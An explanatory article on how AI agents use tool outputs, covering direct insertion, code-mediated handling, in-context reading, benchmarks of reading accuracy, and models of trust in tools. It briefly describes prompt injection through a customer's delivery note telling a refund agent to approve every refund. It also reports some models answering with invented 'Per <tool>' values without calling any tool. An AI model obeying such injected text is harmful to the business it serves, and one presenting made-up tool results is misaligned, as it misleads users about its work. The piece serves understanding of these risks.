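# How AI agents use tool outputs: direct use, synthesis and the risk of unchecked results

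## What a tool output is and how it reaches the model

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which it can call tools, read what they return and choose its next step. The tools are other software, such as a web search, a database, a program that executes code or sometimes a second language model. A tool output is whatever a tool returns after a call. It may be prose, a number, structured data or an error message, and the agent has to turn it into an answer or an action. The agent can use an output as it stands, or weigh it against other outputs and what the model learned in training. Weighing it takes more work and doesn't always happen, even when the model has read the whole output.

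The harm a bad output can do depends on what the agent does next, and agents increasingly change things as well as look things up. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available tools by whether they read data, analyse it or modify something outside the agent, for example by editing files or sending payments. Tools that modify something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from download counts, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, so the percentages are rough, but a shift that large is probably real.

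### The agent loop

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the language model, where the model generates the call and its arguments. To use a database, for example, the model can only write a request in a format that other software recognises, and that software opens the database and carries out the request.

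Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the usual loop. The developer's software sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies the arguments it accepts. If the model's reply contains a call, the software extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool, and sends a new request with the original messages, the model's reply and the tool output. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no call for the software to run. This usually means that the model has written its final answer, though it may also have hit a length limit or refused.

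A model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next words. Each new request includes the earlier material as well as the new. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, for example, a question about the weather in Paris goes back to the model with the tool definition, the model's own call and the tool output before the model can answer. An output that enters the context at the second step is normally still there at the tenth, and the model reads it again with each request.

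In an invented example, a customer writes to an online shop on 20 November 2026 to ask whether it can still refund order 48213, a pair of headphones. The shop's agent has two tools, one that looks up orders in a database and one that searches the shop's policy pages.

1. The customer's question enters the context, next to the descriptions of the two tools.
2. The model writes a call: `get_order(order_id="48213")`.
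3. The shop's software queries the database and adds the result to the context: `{"item": "headphones", "delivered": "2026-11-02", "refund_eligible": true, "customer_note": "Leave with neighbour"}`.
4. The model writes a second call: `search_policy(query="refund period after delivery")`.
5. The software runs the search and adds the best match to the context: "Customers may return items for a full refund within 30 days of delivery."
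6. The model writes its answer. The headphones arrived 18 days ago and the shop accepts returns for 30 days, so the customer can have a refund until 2 December.

The model never accessed the database or the policy pages directly. It also couldn't see how either tool works because, as Anthropic explains, the model receives the schema and the result but never the code in between. The shop's software might recalculate `refund_eligible` every night, or a clerk might tick it by hand and sometimes forget. Unless the tool's description or output includes this information, the model can only rely on the word `true`.

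Some tools run on the model company's own machines. The loop is the same, but the developer is less involved. With Anthropic's web search switched on, the model can search, read the results and search again several times before anything reaches the developer's software, which then receives the answer and a record of what ran.

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the pattern to ReAct, an early prompting method in which a model cycled through a written thought, an action and an observation (the tool output). At that stage, developers got already trained models to use tools by putting instructions and examples in the prompt. From about 2023, researchers began training models to use tools, first on sample calls and later through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training rewards the runs that go well.

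### What the model can answer by itself

Internal knowledge is what the model learned in training and can use without a tool. Papers call it parametric knowledge because training stores it in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. It is enough for many tasks. Anthropic advises developers that summarising, translating and answering general-knowledge questions don't need a tool. Wang and colleagues take a similar view of translation and summarisation, because the obvious tool for either would be another neural network with no great advantage over the model calling it.

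In other cases the model's internal knowledge isn't enough, most obviously when the facts are recent. Training data ends at a certain date. For the model described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that date is 30 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model's reliable knowledge ends in June 2026, although Anthropic released it in September. If the shop rewrote its refund policy in October, neither model could have learned the new policy in training.

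A later training cutoff would not help with private data. The shop's order table is not on the public web, so the model can learn the delivery date of order 48213 only if somebody puts it in the context. Tools also help with exact computation, since a model can make mistakes when it works through a long sum in words and a calculator will not. A model also needs tools to take actions. It can write "I have refunded your order", but the customer gets the money only if a tool issues the refund.

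The model still uses its internal knowledge when it has tool outputs. In the refund example, it counts the days between two dates without a calculator and assumes that the 30 days start on the `delivered` date. It could also recall that many shops set a shorter return period for electronics or refuse to take back opened headphones, which is in neither output. This may not be true of this shop, but it is a reason to check the policy again.

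### Text like any other text

To a person watching the loop, the customer's question and the database record look like different kinds of thing. The model receives both in one stream. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, from the documentation of a widely used library for running language models, points out that a chat with all its speakers is still only a sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Special tokens mark where each message begins and whose it is. In the weather example of Hugging Face's *Tool use*, the developer adds the output to the chat history under the role "tool", and the content is the string "22". Anthropic's format goes a step further in mixing the two: the tool output travels in a message with the role "user", the same role that carries the user's own words, inside a block that labels it as a result. (Several interfaces also accept images and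 files as outputs, which changes little here.)

The labels carry some information. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a result block for an ordinary tool holds an identifier that ties the result to its call, the content, and an optional `is_error` flag. The developer's software sets the flag when the tool fails to run, for instance because a weather service is down. It doesn't set the flag when a query runs without error but fetches the wrong customer's order or a policy page that the shop replaced last month. The content is also optional, so an empty result is valid, and the model has to infer whether it means "no such order" or "something went wrong". OpenAI leaves the format of the output to the developer and adds that the model will interpret the string "as needed".

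The form of an output doesn't show whether it is true, complete or current. The string `"delivered": "2026-11-02"` looks the same whether it came from a courier's scanner or a clerk's guess. A tool can add a date, a source or a confidence score, which can be useful, but these also reach the model as text and can also be wrong.

The problem also arises when an agent reads its own old notes. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) describes an agent that concludes, without checking, that a customer is on the enterprise plan, and saves the conclusion to a memory store. Four days later, another session queries the store. The note comes back as a tool output with a record number and a timestamp, so it looks like the result of a lookup even though nobody has checked the customer's plan.

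That scenario motivated Bronder's study but is not one of its findings. The study tested only whether the packaging of a claim changes how often a model repeats it. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code of a made-up item or abstain, and Bronder planted a wrong code in its context. When the wrong code arrived in a tool output, the model gave it in 14 of 24 trials. When the same claim stood in an earlier message under the model's own role, the model gave the code in none of the 22 trials that Bronder could score. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. This difference could suggest that tool outputs have special authority, but it nearly disappeared when Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records and placed both in the final message, one as a tool output and one as plain text. The model then gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool output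 held it, and in 60 of 60 when the plain text did.

The model evidently did not need the tool label to adopt a false claim. The claim's position and whether the instructions had pointed to it may have mattered more, although the experiments cannot separate these causes. A warning did not clearly help either. In one version of the first experiment, the output had extra fields, including a status of "unchecked", and the model gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, compared with 14 without them. That version changed ten fields at once, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the word "unchecked" by itself.

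Gullibility alone is not a fair explanation for these numbers, because the item was fictional, the record was the only evidence about it, and the model had been told to answer from records. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool for verifying the code. The model used it in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong code. The study covers one model on one artificial task, so its rates can't be assumed to hold for working agents.

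### Using an output inline, or weighing it

In step 3 of the refund example, the record contains `"refund_eligible": true`, and the agent could stop there and tell the customer yes. This is inline use, which means taking one output as it stands, without weighing it against anything else. Software can paste the output straight into the answer without the model reading it (direct insertion), or place it in the context for the model to read first (in-context integration).

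In multi-source synthesis, the agent forms a conclusion from several outputs and its internal knowledge, giving some weight to each. In the refund example, the agent would calculate from the delivery date that 18 days had passed, compare that with the 30 days in the policy, and check that the result matches the `refund_eligible` field. It might also recall that electronics often have their own rules and run a second policy search for headphones. If the field and the policy conflicted, the agent would have to decide which to trust or tell the customer that it could not settle the matter.

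Both ways of working lead to the same "yes" with the outputs shown above, so the customer cannot tell from the answer which one the agent used. Counting tool calls doesn't show this either, because an agent can run the policy search, read the whole passage and still answer from the `refund_eligible` field alone. Even if the agent has read every output, it has weighed that field only if something else, such as the policy passage, could have changed its conclusion.

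Inline use is often sensible. If the customer had only asked when the parcel arrived, the shop's database would be the obvious source, and checking a second one would add at least one more round trip for little benefit. But the agent has to decide whether to use an output inline before it can be sure the output is sound, and researchers have mostly tested how well agents choose and call tools instead. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) observes that existing benchmarks for tool use measure whether agents select and call the right tools, on the assumption that the outputs are reliable.

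That assumption can fail in three ways. An output can be false, for example if the courier scanned the wrong parcel and the headphones actually arrived on 2 October. It can also be incomplete. If the policy search returned the general rule but missed the next paragraph, which gives electronics only 14 days, an agent that carefully combined everything in its context would still promise a refund the shop doesn't owe. Finally, an output can contain an instruction. A customer could type into the delivery note that the agent must approve every refund on the account, and the model could obey as if the shop had written it. This attack is known as prompt injection.

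## Three routes from a tool's output to the agent's answer

A tool's output can reach the agent's answer by three routes, which differ in what the model reads and can therefore question. With direct insertion, the output goes into the answer without the model reading it. With in-context integration, the model reads the output first. In the third route, a program written by the model can calculate with the output or pass it to another tool, and show the model only the end result. Developers can now mix these routes within a single task.

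The survey *Tool learning with large language models* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways of producing an answer into direct insertion and "information integration", its term for in-context integration. Handling outputs in code doesn't fit neatly into either group. A journal accepted the survey in October 2024, about a year before Anthropic published its case for that route.

### Direct insertion

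Qu and colleagues illustrate direct insertion with a question about today's weather. The model writes "It's Weather()", where `Weather()` is a tool call. Software runs the tool and replaces the call with the output, so the user reads "It's rainy." The model finishes writing before the tool runs and never receives the result.

This works well for short, predictable values. The shop from the refund example could answer "When did my parcel arrive?" with a stock sentence and the `delivered` field from the order record. The model couldn't misquote the date, and the shop would avoid a second request to the model.

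The route fails when the output doesn't fit the sentence. Qu and colleagues point out that tool outputs are unpredictable and consider the method suitable only for simple ones. If the weather service is down, the user might read "It's Error 503", but can at least see that something went wrong. If the tool looks up Paris in Texas instead of Paris in France, "It's rainy" reads normally and the user has no reason to doubt it.

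In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to insert tool outputs into its text. To teach it when a tool helps without paying people to write thousands of examples, they had the model write the examples itself. The model was GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters and is small by current standards. Its five tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translation system and a question-answering system that was itself a language model. The method has four steps.

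1. A prompt with a few examples asks the model to add tool calls to ordinary web text. The researchers keep the positions where the model gives a high enough probability to starting a call, and sample several calls at each.
2. Software runs every proposed call and stores the result as text.
3. A filter keeps a call only if its result makes the next few words easier for the model to predict.
4. The researchers insert the surviving calls and results into the text and train the model on it.

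The filter relies on the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. For a call at position $i$ in a text $x$, the loss is

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j \ge i} w_{j-i} \, \log p(x_j \mid z, x_{1:j-1})$$

Here $z$ is whatever the researchers place in front of the text. The weights $w$ count only the next five tokens, falling from one third for the first to one fifteenth for the fifth, so a result has to be useful almost immediately. Schick and colleagues calculate the loss with the call and its result in front, which gives $L_i^+$. They also calculate it with nothing in front and with the call but no result, and the smaller of these two losses is $L_i^-$. The call survives only if

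$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f$$

The result must lower the loss by at least a set margin, $\tau_f$. Comparing against the smaller loss excludes any improvement that comes from a hint already in the question.

One sentence in the paper reads "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Suppose the model proposes dividing 400 by 1400 just before the percentage, and the calculator returns 0.29. That result would make "29%" much easier for the model to predict, so the call would probably be kept. When Schick and colleagues raised the margin from 0.5 to 2.0, the number of calculator examples fell from 3,680 to 138.

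After training, the model writes normally until it produces the marker that precedes a tool result. Software then pauses the model, runs the tool and inserts the output, and the model continues from there. Unlike in the weather example, the model can adapt what it writes next to the output, for instance by turning 0.29 into "29%". On three sets of statements with a missing fact, the trained model beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5 to 19 percentage points, and it also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times its size. It called the question-answering tool in 98% of cases.

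The filter tests whether a result helps predict the text, not whether it is true. If a web page gives a tower's height as 300 metres and the tool correctly returns 330, the result makes "300" harder to predict and the filter drops the call. If the page and the tool give the same wrong height, the filter can keep the call. The model therefore trains almost entirely on cases where the output fits the text that follows, and is not trained to reject an output. In the tests, Schick and colleagues also allowed at most one call per input, to stop the model from calling tools in a loop, so it could not check one tool against another.

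### Passing outputs through code

In the ordinary loop, a model that moves data from one tool to another has to write the data out again. In a November 2025 post, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that downloads a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer record in Salesforce. The transcript enters the context as the output of the first call, and the model then reproduces all of it as an argument of the second. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying mistakes. A short program can move the transcript unchanged.

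Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, part of the company's current documentation, describes how this works with Claude.

1. The model writes a Python program that calls the tools as functions.
2. The program starts in an isolated container and pauses at each tool call, while the developer's software runs the tool and sends back the output.
3. The output goes to the program and stays out of the context. The program can filter it, add it up or pass it to the next tool.
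4. When the program ends, the model receives only its final output and continues with the task.

In OpenAI's similar feature, *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes JavaScript that runs in a fresh, isolated environment, which holds the intermediate results. In both systems, the code inserts intermediate outputs directly into a computation, and the model reads the final output in its context.

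Using a script to process tool outputs can greatly reduce how much the model reads when there is a lot of data and most of it is irrelevant. In Anthropic's example, a model checks whether 20 employees have kept to their expense budgets. If it made one call at a time, it would need 20 round trips and would read thousands of expense items. A script can do all 20 lookups and return only the names of those who overspent, so the model reads a few lines instead of hundreds of kilobytes.

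In Anthropic's measurements, the benefit of programmatic tool calls depended on the task. On two benchmarks for difficult web research, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, adding them to basic search tools improved performance by 11% on average and used 24% fewer input tokens. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, they cut input tokens by about 38% and left accuracy unchanged. But on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies, scores didn't change and costs rose by about 8%. Each turn in τ²-bench needs only one or two calls in sequence, so there is little to save, and the model still has to write the program. The same would apply to the shop's refund agent, which makes one order lookup and one policy search.

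The November post gives a larger drop, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. This figure comes from a worked example, and Anthropic attributes the drop to loading only the tool descriptions that the task needs. It is therefore poor evidence about the benefit of keeping outputs out of the context.

The drawback of the code route is that nobody looks at the intermediate values. Suppose the shop's agent has to total last month's refunds, and one record stores its amount in pence instead of pounds. A model that read the records might notice a £12,900 pair of headphones. If a program adds them up, the model sees only the inflated total, which doesn't show the cause of the error.

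Sensible-looking code can hide a tool's failure from the model. Sample code in Anthropic's documentation fetches a server's log, keeps the lines that contain "ERROR", and prints their count and the last ten. If the log tool failed and returned "Error: Query timeout", which is how a sample error message elsewhere on the same page begins, the code would find no match because it searches for "ERROR" in capitals. It would print "Found 0 errors", and the model would have every reason to report that there were none.

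Some experimental evidence suggests that seeing the data helps a model even when a program does the processing. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, gave 15 models questions about real outputs from travel, shopping and company-filing services. In one experiment, the models had to write a Python function to find the answer. They did best when the prompt contained the full output. When the output was too long to include, a shortened copy worked better than the schema alone, which lists the fields and their types. For example, a schema can list a price as a text string without showing that every price starts with "USD", so a program that expects plain digits may fail.

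The model can reduce the risk by writing checks into the program, such as a rule that stops it if a list is empty or an amount exceeds some limit, but it has to choose these checks before it has the data. It can also print and read a few rows before writing the full program, though this adds another round trip. OpenAI's guide to its GPT-5.6 model recommends the feature for bounded workflows that "do not require fresh model judgment between each step". That seems like the right test, although a developer can't always know in advance which steps will need judgment.

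Keeping outputs away from the model can also protect personal data. Anthropic describes a set-up in which customers' real email addresses and phone numbers pass from a spreadsheet to Salesforce while the model sees only placeholders. The same separation can stop a hidden instruction in the data from reaching the model that plans the task. Even so, Anthropic warns that a tool output can contain executable code, which becomes dangerous if the program or any software around it runs the output instead of treating it as text.

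### In-context integration

Most systems in Qu and colleagues' survey put the tool's output in the model's context. Of the three routes, only this one lets the model compare the output itself with other information. It also exposes the model to everything in the output, including any irrelevant, confusing or hostile parts.

A tool's output must first fit in the agent's context. Kate and colleagues found that about a fifth of the outputs they collected would not fit in a context of 65,000 tokens, and the longest response from the company-filing service was nearly five million characters. Developers can shorten an output in several ways, and Qu and colleagues describe a system for each.

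- **Truncation.** ToolLLaMA cuts the output off at a length limit. This is simple, but the cut can remove the very passage that answers the question, and an agent that doesn't notice the gap may give a false answer.
- **Compression.** ReCOMP uses a separate compressor to condense a long text into its most useful parts. This can preserve something near the end that truncation would lose, provided that the compressor recognises it as useful.
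- **Extraction with a schema.** RestGPT picks out what it needs with the help of documentation prepared in advance, which describes the output's format, gives examples and lists possible errors. This depends on someone having written the documentation and kept it up to date.
- **Extraction with a custom function.** In ConAgents, a second agent writes a function for the particular output, so no schema is necessary. The function can of course contain mistakes of its own.

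All of these methods share a weakness with the code route because they select what to keep before the main model has read anything. In preliminary tests, Kate and colleagues found that summaries of structured outputs lost relationships between the fields. A summary of a hotel's rooms might include every price and every room type but omit which price belongs to which type.

### Training a model to use what it reads

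Toolformer learned from examples that the researchers had filtered. More recent methods let the model practise with the tool through reinforcement learning. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way, using a code interpreter and competition mathematics.

The model was first trained on worked solutions in which code and its results replaced hand calculations. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, where it attempts a problem in words and writes code for calculations. When a piece of code is complete, the model pauses while an isolated interpreter runs it, and the result or error message is added to the text. The model reads this and continues, often writing more code, until it gives a final answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, with no separate reward for code that is neat or runs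 successfully.

Each attempt now includes the interpreter's output, which the model didn't write. Without a correction, training would push the model to predict that output, even though the interpreter is there so that the model doesn't have to. Feng and colleagues therefore calculate the loss only on the model's own words and code. The model can still read the interpreter's output and use it in everything it writes afterwards. They report that this keeps training stable. Schick and colleagues, by contrast, used a standard training objective on text that included the tool results.

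On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the finished model scored 67.0%. A version that Feng and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning without the interpreter scored 40.0%, despite more than twice as many training steps. After training on the worked solutions alone, the model scored about the same with the interpreter, 40.9%. Practising with the tool therefore added another 26 points. The model also learned to correct its code after an error message. Current models score much higher, but the comparison still isolates the effect of practice.

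A code interpreter is unusually trustworthy because it accurately reports what the code computed. The result can still be wrong if the model's code is wrong, and the reward somewhat encourages the model to catch such errors. But relying on the interpreter nearly always helps, so training only with such a tool doesn't encourage a model to learn to recognize when a database is out of date or a web page is inaccurate.

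### How accurately models read

Kate and colleagues tested how well models read tool outputs, separately from the rest of an agent's work. Their 1,298 questions concern outputs in JSON, the nested format of labelled fields used for the shop's order record. Of these, 580 require finding a single value, such as the size of a hotel room. Another 394 require listing all entries that meet a condition, such as hotels with free parking, and 324 require combining several entries, for example by counting them. The models read the output and then either answered directly or wrote a program to find the answer.

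The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for the two commercial models in the study. The prompt included the schema each time.

| Model | Method | Single value | Filtering | Combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Answers directly | 95.7 | 44.7 | 56.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Writes a program | 78.8 | 64.2 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | Answers directly | 90.5 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | Writes a program | 79.7 | 60.7 | 84.6 |

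Both models are better at finding a single value by reading, and better at filtering and combining values by writing a program. In this setting, all 15 models did better at filtering and combining when they wrote programs. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b had the best overall score, 83.2%, when it wrote programs. It scored only 28.0% when it answered directly, but part of that gap is probably due to format, because the scoring required an exact match and a model could lose marks for adding extra words to a correct answer.

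When Kate and colleagues increased the tool output from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large, the worst affected model. Models also did better when the relevant record was near the end. In another test, Kate and colleagues used the known answers to cut each output down to the relevant parts, from about 61,000 characters to 5,000 on average, and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points. No real system can do this, because it would need to know the answer first, but the test shows how much irrelevant material lowers accuracy. This effect may also help explain why Anthropic's search agents did better when a program filtered the results.

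Many of the mistakes would be hard to spot from the answer alone. Models often chose the right field from the wrong record, for instance by giving the area of a different type of room. In one case, a passenger was flying from Munich to Stockholm with a change in Helsinki, and the question asked where flight 1406, the first leg, arrived. The correct answer was Helsinki, but the model gave Stockholm, where the journey ended. Stockholm was in the output under the label "arrivalAirport", so checking that the answer appeared in the output would not have caught the error.

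The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are surely better at reading tool outputs. Code's advantage in filtering and counting is likely to last longer, because a program applies the same rule to every record, however many there are. Anthropic still recommends code for filtering and aggregating large results in its 2026 documentation.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether a model that has read a tool's output uses it. The benchmark contains 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool that returns a made-up value conflicting with what the model probably remembers. For example, a share-price tool might return $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. The other 250 are general questions that the model should answer without a tool. Fixed rules and two language models label each response,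 and the majority label is final.

Soni distinguishes four kinds of failure. The model can skip a call it needs or make an unnecessary one. It can also ignore the tool's result, usually by giving another value or leaving the result out, or invent details, such as a date or a statistic, that the tool never returned. The clean-use rate is the share of responses with none of these failures, measured on tasks that need a tool.

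Grok-4.3 had the highest clean-use rate of the 19 models, at 86.33%. It skipped the call in 11.80% of tasks, ignored the result in 1.74% and invented details in 0.13%. When it did call the tool, it used the result cleanly about 98% of the time. Older and smaller models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result in 30.43% of tasks, and Llama-3.1-70B in 11.17%. No model invented details in more than 2.42% of tasks. The labellers agreed only moderately on which responses ignored the result, so small differences between the low rates mean little.

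Two other models made no valid tool calls on the tasks that needed one, and Soni left them out of the ranking. But some of their answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values, so a user would have taken them for answers from a tool. For one of the two models, Soni suspects that the test software may have contributed.

A high clean-use rate shows that a model reports what the tool returned, not that it would detect a false output. Soni's prompt for the finance tasks calls the tool return "ground truth" and instructs the model to report it even if it contradicts the model's memory. The model may add that a value looks unusual, but only after giving it. An agent that accepted every tool output unchecked could therefore score 100%. This design is reasonable for catching models that report stale memories instead of fresh data, but it rewards inline use.

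Models that handle clean tool outputs well can apparently still struggle with damaged ones. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on 15,456 tasks, disturbing one part of the process at a time: the tool's interface, the user's request, the tool's output or the software environment. Disturbing the output caused the most trouble.

### The routes side by side

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | What the model reads | Where it breaks |
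|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct insertion | A short value and a sentence with a gap for it | The completed sentence | Nothing before the value goes in; in Toolformer, the value before the next words | Errors or unexpected formats end up in the answer, and a wrong value can fit the sentence perfectly |
| Passing through code | Outputs of one or more tools, often large | A filtered list, a total or an action by another tool | The program's final output | The program processes bad intermediate values as if they were good, and its checks cover only problems that the model foresaw |
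| In-context integration | The full output or a shortened version | An answer or another call, in the model's own words | The output, together with the rest of the context | Long outputs cause misreadings, shortening can remove the answer, and the model can adopt a false value that it has read correctly |

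## Weighing one tool output against what the model already knows

A model can read a tool output correctly and still have reason to doubt it because it remembers a different answer. In the simplest case, the model has only these two answers to go on. Basic probability gives a rule for choosing between them, and recent experiments show how far models depart from it.

### The switching rule

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question from its internal knowledge and is right with probability $p$. A tool answers the same question and is right with probability $r$. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are also independent, the odds of the model's answer against the tool's are

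$$p(1-r) : (1-p)r$$

The left side is the probability that the model is right and the tool is wrong, and the right side is the reverse. The right side is larger exactly when $r$ is larger than $p$, so the model should switch only if the tool is more reliable than the model on this question.

Suppose a tool that is right 80% of the time disagrees with the model. If the model is right 90% of the time, the odds that its answer is right rather than the tool's are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.18 to 0.08. The model's answer is then right with probability 0.18/0.26, about 0.69, so the model should keep it, though with less confidence than before. If the model is right only 70% of the time, the odds are 0.14 to 0.24 and the probability is about 0.37, so the model should switch to the tool's answer.

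If only two answers are possible and the model and the tool disagree, one of them must be right. With more possible answers, both can be wrong, and the agent may do best to trust neither. Cases where both are right count equally towards $p$ and $r$, so with two answers the more reliable side is the better bet in a disagreement, even if their errors are linked. Linked errors only change how much better it is. The rule also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which is often false. A shop might rather pay a few refunds it doesn't owe than refuse one that it does.

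The hardest requirement is that the agent knows $p$ and $r$ for each question. For the delivery date of order 48213, $p$ is close to zero, so even a badly kept database is the better source. But $p$ is close to one for the number of days in March, and a web page that gives a different number probably has a typo. The value of $r$ must cover the whole call, including any mistake the model makes in calling the tool.

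Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues came close to testing the rule directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city and measured the probability each model gave its choice. In a second prompt, they told the model what another language model had answered and how accurate that adviser was, from 50% to 100%. They had invented the adviser, so they could set both as they liked. They could also hide the model's first answer from it, which nobody can do with a human subject.

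The main model was Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. When it could not see its first answer, it changed that answer too readily. Under Bayes' rule, a model should keep its answer when its confidence exceeds the adviser's accuracy. With an adviser that was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, Gemma still switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 77%. With advisers that were right 60% and 70% of the time, the cut-off rose to 92% and 96%. A few of these switches were noise, since the model sometimes changed its answer without any advice. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

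Opposing advice led the model to change its answer in 39% of cases when its first answer was visible, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. Seeing its own answer without any advice made the model overconfident by about 21 percentage points.

This may matter for agents because everything they write stays in the context. An agent that writes down a guess before calling a tool could defend that guess, while one that calls the tool first could accept whatever it returns. This extrapolates from advice to tool outputs, and nearly all the detailed results come from one model, though GPT-4o also showed both tendencies.

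### How much authority a tool output should have

The switching rule chooses one answer and drops the other. In practice a model has some confidence in each possible answer, and a tool output shifts it by degrees. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, model this shift. They write $P(a)$ for the probability that the model gives to an answer $a$ before it uses the tool, and $Q(a)$ for the probability that the tool output supports. The revised belief $R(a)$ is

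$$R(a) \propto P(a)^{1-\lambda}\, Q(a)^{\lambda}$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. This is called logarithmic pooling, because it takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the two probabilities. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and Zhao and colleagues call it the tool's authority. At 0 the model ignores the output, and at 1 it replaces its own belief with what the output supports.

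The formula is simpler in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for 50% and about 2.2 for 90%. Let $\eta$ be the log-odds of the correct answer before the tool call, $\nu$ the log-odds that the output supports, and $\rho$ the log-odds afterwards. With two possible answers,

$$\rho = (1-\lambda)\,\eta + \lambda\,\nu$$

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, the output supports it at only 60%, and the authority is one half. The average of the two log-odds, 2.2 and 0.41, is about 1.3, so the model's confidence in the correct answer falls to 79% even though the output favoured it.

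The theorem says when the authority should be zero. Tool outputs vary, so Zhao and colleagues treat the log-odds that the tool will support as a random quantity, $M$, with average $\mathbb{E}[M]$. They score the revised belief by the logistic loss, a penalty that grows as the correct answer gets less probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-((1-\lambda)\eta + \lambda M)}\right)\right]$$

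As $\lambda$ rises from zero, this loss initially changes at the rate $-(1-p)(\mathbb{E}[M]-\eta)$. If $\eta$ is at least as large as $\mathbb{E}[M]$, that rate is zero or positive. Because the loss is convex in $\lambda$, its slope never decreases, so the loss can't fall later and zero authority is the best choice. If $\eta$ is smaller than $\mathbb{E}[M]$, a little authority reduces the loss.

The theorem is correct, but it depends on averaging. If the output in the example were independent evidence, Bayes' rule would add its log-odds to the model's instead of averaging them, and confidence would rise from 90% to 93%. A careful reasoner need not ignore weak evidence that points the right way. The theorem also gives all outputs the same authority in advance, whereas an agent can read each output and judge whether it looks sound. The theorem is best understood as describing the danger when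 a model treats a tool as a rival opinion, and whether models do this has to be tested empirically.

### What happens to answers that were already right

Zhao and colleagues tested three open models with 9 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and mathematics. The models could run Python and search Wikipedia. The researchers measured how much probability the model gave to each option before and after tool calls. They couldn't observe the tool's expected support, so they estimated it from the average result of similar cases.

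About 84,000 of these comparisons used Qwen3-Coder-30B, the main model. When the model's initial belief in the correct answer was stronger than the tool's estimated support, 15.2% of cases flipped from a right answer to a wrong one. When it was not stronger, 0.5% did. The two other models showed the same pattern, with 33.0% against 0.9% and 24.5% against 0.1%.

Part of this gap is built into the method. An answer that is already wrong can't flip from right to wrong, and many of the cases below the threshold started that way. The estimate of the tool's support also comes from how similar cases turned out, so the cases above the threshold are ones where confidence tended to fall. A simpler comparison uses only cases where the model assigned the correct answer a probability of at least 80% beforehand. In 16.3% of these, that probability dropped from above one half to below it. When the researchers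 shuffled the changes among questions of similar difficulty, the share was 10.3%. This suggests that difficulty and chance explain over half of the flips, and that a real effect explains the rest.

The tools still did far more good than harm, raising the probability of the correct answer by 17 percentage points on average across all comparisons. The harm came where the model was already confident, and may have been partly due to its instructions not to guess and to verify facts and calculations with tools.

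Larger commercial models show a similar split. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models each school-level arithmetic problem eight times without tools and called a problem simple if the model got it right at least half the time. With tools, average accuracy across six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on harder ones.

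Tool use probably lowers scores on simple problems by less than the measured drop. Some problems counted as simple only because the model got lucky the first time, so its scores on them would fall in a second round with or without tools. GPT-5.2 lost more than four points on simple problems, although it made only one tool call for every ten of them. To explain the whole drop, more than 40% of those calls would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one, which seems unlikely for a model that good at arithmetic.

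A better-supported finding is that models don't reserve tools for the questions that need them. The six models made 0.53 calls per simple problem and 0.58 per hard one. Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to training that, like ReTool's, rewards only a correct final answer, so an unnecessary call doesn't reduce the reward. When they added a reward for efficiency, a 7-billion-parameter model made 67% fewer calls with no loss of accuracy. Skipping needless calls also leaves an agent with fewer outputs to weigh against what it already knows.

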